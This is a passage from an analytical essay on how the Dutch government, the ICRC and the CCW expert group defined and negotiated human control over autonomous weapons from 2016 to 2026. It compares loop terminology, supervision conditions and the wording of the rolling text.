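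However, the Dutch standard also requires enough information about the target, the weapon and the surroundings, because the advisers adopted Horowitz and Scharre's list of elements. They also agreed with Article 36 about the fire button. The table applies the loop and the information requirement separately to some cases, most of which the advisers did not discuss.

| Weapon and use | People in the wider loop? | Enough information at launch? |
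|---|---|---|
| Sensor-fused shell fired at tanks in an empty desert | Yes | Yes |
| Harpy sent for two hours over a coast with only military radars | Yes | Probably |
| The same Harpy near a civilian airport | Yes | Only if its criteria exclude the airport's radar |
| Anti-personnel mine left in the ground for years | Yes | No |
| Weapon that learns for itself what kinds of object to attack | Partly; they launch it but don't define its targets | No |

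Nearly every case meets the test in the loop column, so the members of parliament were right that requiring a human in the wider loop is a poor limit. The information column does distinguish between the cases. The advisers wrote that control is stronger when a weapon has a limited task, operates briefly, moves little and works in stable surroundings. I think they would have avoided much of the criticism if they had put those limits first and left out the loop.

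When GreenLeft asked about a weapon that attacks several times, the ministers answered that *every* attack must be under meaningful human control, a restriction that could matter a good deal. Their answer is close to Article 36's demand for control over "individual attacks". But because nobody can stop an autonomous weapon as the Dutch define it, all of that control would have to come from planning done before the first attack.

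Welsh (2019) drafted two protocols to try to put the idea into treaty language. The first requires a human in the loop between selecting and engaging a target. The second, based on the Dutch concept, also counts defining "target classes", the kinds of thing the weapon may attack, as part of the loop. This gives the wider loop a definite limit. The second draft could prohibit a weapon that adds buses to its target classes without human input, but it would still allow one that hits a bus by mistake while looking for troop carriers.

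### The Dutch change of mind on new law

At the CCW meeting of April 2016, the Netherlands proposed a guide to how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, including the role of meaningful human control in weapon reviews. In 2017 it submitted two papers to the Group of Governmental Experts, one on "various dimensions" of the technology and one, written with Switzerland, on weapon reviews. Both appear in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The proposed guide and the paper on weapon reviews were consistent with the view that states should apply existing law.

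The Dutch government later gave up the main conclusion it had drawn from the wider loop in 2016, that human control needed no new rules. The advisers had recommended a review after five years, and their 2021 update found that the development and use of autonomous weapons had increased significantly. The Dutch government (2022) replied with what it called a "recalibrated" position. By 2023 it was asking for a legally binding document, and in the Dutch government's *Opening statement 2nd session of the GGE LAWS 2023, Geneva* (2023) its delegate wanted an explicit reference to "human judgement and control". In a 2024 submission, the government called for a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international law and for regulation of the others.

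### The ICRC's three conditions

In their 2016 answers, the Dutch ministers quoted the ICRC's remark that it "remains unclear" whether control during development and deployment could make up for little or no control during operation.

In June 2018 the ICRC brought together independent experts in robotics and artificial intelligence to learn from civilian machines, such as industrial robots, aircraft autopilots and self-driving cars. It combined their discussion with further research in the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a paper for the CCW's expert group. Here "human-on-the-loop" means supervisory control, in which a person watches the system and can intervene or switch it off. The operator needs three things:

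- **Situational awareness:** knowing what the system is doing and what is around it.
- **Time:** enough of it to intervene.
- **A mechanism:** a communication link or physical controls with which to take back control or deactivate the system.

Under Human Rights Watch's 2012 definition, a human is on the loop if an override exists, which is roughly the ICRC's third condition alone. The first two conditions address the doubts Heyns raised in 2013 about information and time. An inspector can ask whether the ICRC's conditions are met for each weapon, crew and situation separately. "Enough time" is not a fixed number of seconds, but a navy can measure how long its crews need and compare that with the time available when using the weapon.

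### The Goalkeeper under the three conditions

The Goalkeeper is a good case because the Dutch advisers themselves wrote that its controllers may be unable to step in before a wrong engagement, although they can shut the system down afterwards. In their request for advice, the ministers had also said that crews set such weapons to work more automatically when the threat is greater and there is less time.

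Suppose that the gun opens fire at 1.5 kilometres and that, as in the earlier example, an operator needs eight seconds to use the override. The distances and speeds here are invented. A missile the radar picks up at three kilometres, flying at 300 metres a second, reaches firing range in five seconds. A drone it picks up at five kilometres, flying at 50 metres a second, takes 70 seconds.

| Condition | Fast missile | Slow drone |
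|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | A radar track, with no time to check it | Time to look through a camera and call nearby ships |
| Enough time | No: 5 seconds available, 8 needed | Yes: 70 seconds available, 8 needed |
| Mechanism | Yes | Yes |
| Effective supervision of the first shot? | No | Yes, if the camera or the calls can identify the drone |

The crew is "on the loop" in both columns under the old definition, but under the ICRC's conditions it supervises the gun effectively only against the drone. The shutdown the advisers mentioned can protect a second friendly aircraft after the gun has hit one, so the crew may meet the time condition for later shots even when it does not meet it for the first shot.

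Meeting all three conditions gives the operator a fair chance to intervene, but the operator may still not do so. The ICRC warned that supervision is "not a panacea", because operators may trust the machine too readily or lose track of what is happening. It also mentioned the "moral buffer", a sense of distance that can lead people to feel the machine is responsible for its actions.

### From one condition to a set of limits

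The ICRC called supervision, intervention and the ability to deactivate "absolute minimum requirements" for countering the risk that users don't know exactly what an autonomous weapon will attack, or when and where. This went further than its 2016 position, when it had asked for deactivation only "if need be". The Dutch standard allows both the sensor-fused shell and the use of the Goalkeeper against fast missiles. Taken strictly, the ICRC's requirements rule out the shell, because nobody can recall it once it is fired, and they are hard to reconcile with that use of the Goalkeeper.

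In practice the two positions were closer than this suggests. The Dutch ministers thought that, with 2016 technology, commanders could lawfully use such weapons in very few situations. The ICRC doubted that commanders could do so outside "the narrowest of scenarios and the simplest of environments".

The ICRC's second way to reduce the risk was to limit the weapon's task, surroundings, operating time and area. Such limits, which Norway had relied on in 2014, can work even when nobody can react quickly enough.

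*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020) developed this combination. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, writing for the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), sorted practical measures into limits on how the weapon operates, controls on the environment, and arrangements for people to supervise the weapon and step in. Human-on-the-loop control belongs to the last group, so it became one measure among several.

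On 12 May 2021 the ICRC called for new binding rules. It wanted states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended a combination of limits on the kinds of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations of use. It also asked for effective supervision with timely intervention and deactivation, which restates the substance of its 2019 conditions without the loop term.

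The Goalkeeper does well on most of these. Its targets are missiles, and it usually fires where there are few civilians. Sari (2026) describes this as the typical use of autonomous weapons so far, but expects artificial intelligence to extend their use to more kinds of target and more complicated places. The gun does worst on timely intervention. The word "combination" leaves unclear whether strict limits on place and target can make up for that, or whether every weapon must satisfy every item. A navy would prefer the first reading, but the phrase "absolute minimum" in the 2019 paper supports the second.

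### The three categories in writing for policymakers

Writers who explain the subject to officials have also kept the original three loop terms. In *Mapping the Debate on LAWS at the CCW*, a paper for a network of European research institutes, Boulanin (2016) reproduces Human Rights Watch's definitions of in, on and out of the loop. He uses them in his first footnote to explain what a human role in targeting might look like. He uses the newer phrase when he sorts governments into four groups by position, one of which consists of states that welcome meaningful human control as a framework for discussion.

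Legislators are less careful about the difference. DiNapoli cites Bill Foster, a member of the US House of Representatives, who argued in December 2024 for making AI decisions with "a very strong human in the loop". The 2012 definition does not allow for degrees of being in the loop, so Foster evidently wanted the old phrase to cover the quality of a person's control as well.

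## The CCW negotiating text of 2024–2026

In 2023 the CCW states gave the Group of Governmental Experts three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus. The mandate's phrase "without prejudging its nature" left open whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, produced a draft in July 2024 and kept revising it, so delegates called it the rolling text. Officially, the group adopted the final version on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch proposed on the evening of the 4th to "stop the clock".

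### Five wordings for the human role

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the complete version of 18 December 2025, requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and does not contain the word "meaningful". The wording for other dates comes from Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), a summary in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) and the UN's transcripts.

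| Version | Words for the human role |
|---|---|
| 26 July 2024 | Context-appropriate human involvement and judgement |
| 8 November 2024 | Context-appropriate human control and judgement |
| 18 December 2025 | Context-appropriate human judgement and control |
| July 2026 draft report | Human judgement and control |
| September 2026 final report | Control and human judgment |

Much like the American word "appropriate", "context-appropriate" means that what a person must do depends on the weapon and the setting. The December version also has both "judgement" and "control", which had been competing terms before 2020. A group of states supported the compromise in a joint paper, *CCW/MSP/2025/WP.5* (2025), which noted "growing convergence" around it. Human Rights Watch did not insist on "meaningful" either. Its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) treated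 the old and new phrases as alternatives and said that "the characterization is more important than the specific term". Others minded the change more, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event on 1 September 2026 whose title ended with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

Human Rights Watch was more concerned about what follows when control is missing. According to Digital Watch, the November 2024 version prohibited states from employing weapons that operate without context-appropriate control. The December 2025 version prohibits using weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Control appears later in the text, as something "needed to ensure" that states obey the law. None of the prohibitions depends on it, whereas Article 36 had wanted to ban weapons that lacked meaningful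 human control.

In den Bosch also moved the phrase from Box II of the text to Box III. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report Vol 14 No 1* records his explanation that Box II covered existing humanitarian law and Box III covered obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The move made human control look more like a new duty, and several governments later stated on the record that it was not a new duty.

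### The ship's gun under the new definition

The December 2025 version characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. The final report, which the lawyer Aurel Sari analyses in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), replaces "can" with "capable of" and adds that the engagement results in loss of life.

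The table applies these definitions and the earlier ones to a ship's gun that fires by itself while its crew has time to stop it.

| Definition | What decides the case | The gun |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch, 2012 | The operator can override it | On the loop |
| US directive, 2012 | It selects and engages by itself, and operators can end the engagement in time | Autonomous, in the human-supervised subclass |
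| Heyns, 2013 | The override works in practice | On the loop |
| Rolling text, December 2025 | It can do all three tasks without an operator's intervention | Lethal autonomous weapon system |
| Final report, September 2026 | It is capable of doing so with lethal results | Lethal autonomous weapon system |

The text keeps "select", "engage" and the absence of human intervention from the definitions of 2012 and 2013, but drops the middle category, on the loop. A crew that watches and never uses its veto has not intervened, so its gun belongs in the same class as one that nobody can stop, as it did under the ICRC's 2014 definition. The drafters also dropped "once activated", the words that the US directive and Heyns had used to set aside earlier human decisions. Instead, a subparagraph in the December version keeps a weapon in the class even if an operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)",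 so the speed and altitude values that the crew enters do not count as intervention.

The July 2024 version extended the definition to weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation". This resembles Human Rights Watch's 2012 rule about very limited supervision but is broader, because "input" can mean a command as well as a veto. It would have covered Article 36's sailor, who presses a fire button whenever a lamp lights up. Article 36 supported the sentence as a guard against "bad-faith interpretations". The December 2025 version omits the sentence, so a government could now argue that the sailor intervenes before every shot and that the gun is outside the definition.

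Before the group adopted the final definition, In den Bosch read out the understandings behind it. He said that the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, and that neither what a system was designed for nor its primary function matters. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on purpose and function. A gun meant to shoot down missiles is therefore covered if it can also pick out and shoot down a crewed helicopter.

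Alston's 2010 report sometimes judged sentry guns by how soldiers used them and sometimes by what the guns could do. The final definition depends on what a weapon can do. If the South Korean tower really can fire on its own, it is a lethal autonomous weapon system even when an operator approves every shot.

But In den Bosch's other recorded understanding, of the phrase "specific group of targets", depends on use. The phrase evidently marks an exclusion. He explained that it means a group chosen by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation, and not a class of targets from which the system chooses. The US directive uses nearly the same distinction to define semi-autonomous weapons. A sensor-fused shell fired at a known column of tanks would seem to be excluded, whereas the same shell fired at a wood where tanks might be hiding would not. Yet the shell has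 the same capability in both cases, and if capability governs "the whole of what follows", it is hard to see why the officer's knowledge should change the shell's classification.

Sari raises the different problem of where the weapon ends. Earlier drafts required components to be "functionally integrated", while the final report requires only that they are "operating together". In den Bosch said the two phrases meant the same thing. Sari doubts it, because one drone in a network may spot a target, software elsewhere may check it, and a third machine may fire, with the roles changing from one attack to the next. Sensors that are not weapons might then need the legal review that treaty law requires for new weapons.

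### The measures

The December 2025 version lists measures by which states "should" ensure human judgement and control:

- **Command:** a responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations.
- **Scale:** those responsible can anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
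- **Changes:** the weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, for example through machine learning during the mission.
- **Stopping:** someone can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- **Place and target:** the weapon stays within a defined perimeter, and its users restrict it to military objects.

In 2013, Article 36 asked states to disclose limits on duration and area. Thirteen years later, the text still gives no figures for either. The ICRC told delegates in the last week that the measures "don't prescribe specific thresholds" and argued that they should therefore not be weakened further.

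The human on the loop remains only in the measure on stopping, where the wording "and/or" makes human supervision optional. A sensor-fused shell that disables itself after finding no target could satisfy this measure even though nobody can recall the shell once it is fired. The ICRC's 2019 conditions, taken strictly, rule out such a shell.

The limit on engagements, the most practical of the measures, disappeared from the Chair's proposals in the final week. It was also the measure closest to Article 36's original demand for control over individual attacks. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked for it to be restored. Norway argued that a weapon is more likely to keep doing what its commander intended if it needs fresh authorisation after a set number of engagements. A drone carrying six missiles might, for example, need its operator's authorisation again after firing two. Norway accepted that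 the broader term "scale of operation" already covered the point, but it wanted the guidance to be as concrete as possible.

The ICRC also objected in its August paper that the July draft no longer restricted targets to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank is a lawful target whatever its crew is doing, but a civilian bus is a lawful target only while it carries troops. A weapon that has been searching for the bus for two hours may strike it when schoolchildren are on board. The ICRC also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which it had sought since 2021, but the July draft did not include one.

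In January 2026 Human Rights Watch complained that the December version no longer required a weapon's effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. By July the draft report again had a paragraph with those four words.

Under the December version, states should also take steps against automation bias. The text doesn't mention the opposite error, distrusting a machine that is right, which the crew of the *Vincennes* made.

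### "Control and human judgment"

The last change to the phrase, in the Chair's new version, turned "human judgment and control" into "control and human judgment", so that "human" applied only to "judgment" instead of to both nouns. The automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that delegates spent much of an afternoon on the change.

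Israel welcomed the change. It had objected to the old word order because the phrase could suggest ongoing human control, whereas people might exercise judgment through a weapon's design, its operating limits and the decision to activate it. Britain and Japan also supported the new order, and Britain said that human mechanisms of control were "only one facet" of the controls a force might need. Norway was "very skeptical", and Pakistan warned that readers might think "a machine could control itself". Greece, Panama, Canada and Colombia preferred the original order but could accept the new one, some with conditions.

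Suppose that software makes a drone turn back whenever it reaches the edge of a box on the map. In Britain's view, this boundary is a control that need not involve a person at that moment. Pakistan would answer that the control is human because a person drew the box. Neither view would require a change to the drone. The grammar matters mainly because it affects how easily a state could later claim that controls built into the machine are enough.

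The more practical argument was over the next sentence. In den Bosch had proposed that people may exercise control "directly or indirectly, provided they determine" from the anticipated effects that the attack will be lawful. Norway objected that this suggests a decision made before activation is always enough. Ireland wanted people to remain able to act on their judgment while the weapon operates.

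The difference between the Chair's sentence and Ireland's matters when military plans change, which was Sassòli's concern. In the earlier bridge example, the commander may have correctly determined at six that the attack would be lawful, but the enemy column turns back at eight. That determination could be enough under the Chair's sentence, whereas Ireland's requires that someone still be able to stop the weapon at eight. Pakistan drew this distinction between care, which is a standard of conduct, and capacity, which is "an ability to act".

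Singapore thought the Irish wording was unworkable. It argued that when an air-defence weapon has only seconds before a missile arrives, a person is unlikely to have the cognitive ability to intervene meaningfully, and that a duty of constant control seemed to contradict "the very notion of autonomy". Norway replied that the wording did not require constant control. It required that whenever the law calls for a judgment, a person must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that moment. This answers Singapore's objection for a missile over open sea, where nothing is likely to change in five seconds, but it helps less if an airliner enters the gun's field of fire during that time.

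Delegates also disagreed about whether the measures were compulsory. Israel wanted to introduce them with "can include, where appropriate", and Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations. The ICRC said all of them were required, though their details would vary. Pakistan preferred mandatory wording but suggested a compromise: "If we cannot make it mandatory, let's not make it optional either."

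The final report has the reversed order. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require "constant direct human control". According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria regretted that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute". Human Rights Watch called the report "significantly watered down".

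### Loop terms in the text and the speeches

The December 2025 version does not contain "in the loop", "on the loop", "out of the loop" or "wider loop". The terms are also absent from the opening definitions of June and September 2026, where a drafter would have had most use for them, and from the ICRC's August paper, which covers the whole set of measures.

The first thirteen speakers in the afternoon debate on control, twelve states and the ICRC, did not use a loop term either. None of them said "meaningful human control", though Bangladesh spoke of "meaningful human judgment and control". A week later, Russia, Britain, Austria and China were the first to respond to the finished report. Russia and Austria spoke of human control, and none of the four mentioned a loop. The sample is small, and several speeches were transcribed from interpretation. But the loop terms would have suited the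 subject. Singapore used its missile example to make the same point that Heyns made in 2013 about a human on the loop with too little time, but did not use the term.

The ICRC's other old term, "critical functions", has lasted better. In den Bosch used it in the title of a 2025 background paper, which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. "Meaningful" also remains in national use. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a paper by the German Bundestag's research service, groups its criteria under "meaningful/effective human control" (*bedeutsamer/wirksamer menschlicher Kontrolle*). The service completed the paper on 6 November, two months after the experts in Geneva had settled on different wording.

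### The decision of November 2026

The expert group recommended that the CCW Review Conference endorse the set of elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Austria wanted the elements to become the basis for negotiating a protocol. Türkiye said they should not be a step towards a binding instrument. Russia accepted that human control was important but thought each state should choose its own forms and methods of control, which would leave little to include in an agreed standard.

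More than 100 states wanted new law, according to a Guardian report that Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) summarises. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty within a year. In March, Russia and the United States were among the states opposing new binding rules, ThePrint reported. All 128 parties had to agree on a mandate, and an all-night session failed to overcome Russia's objections to one for a treaty. Just before five in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the conference adopted a weaker mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might not be legally binding.

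The group now has until 2028 to write the rules. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, dates the decision to the 20th and reports that the states left it to the group to recommend whether the document should be legally binding.

The mandate text that Bot Mutiny quotes concerns procedure and does not fix a phrase for human control. The group last agreed on "control and human judgment", so that is the likely starting point. But the group recommended its elements without prejudice to later talks, so Norway can ask to restore the old word order, and Israel can block the change because the group works by consensus.
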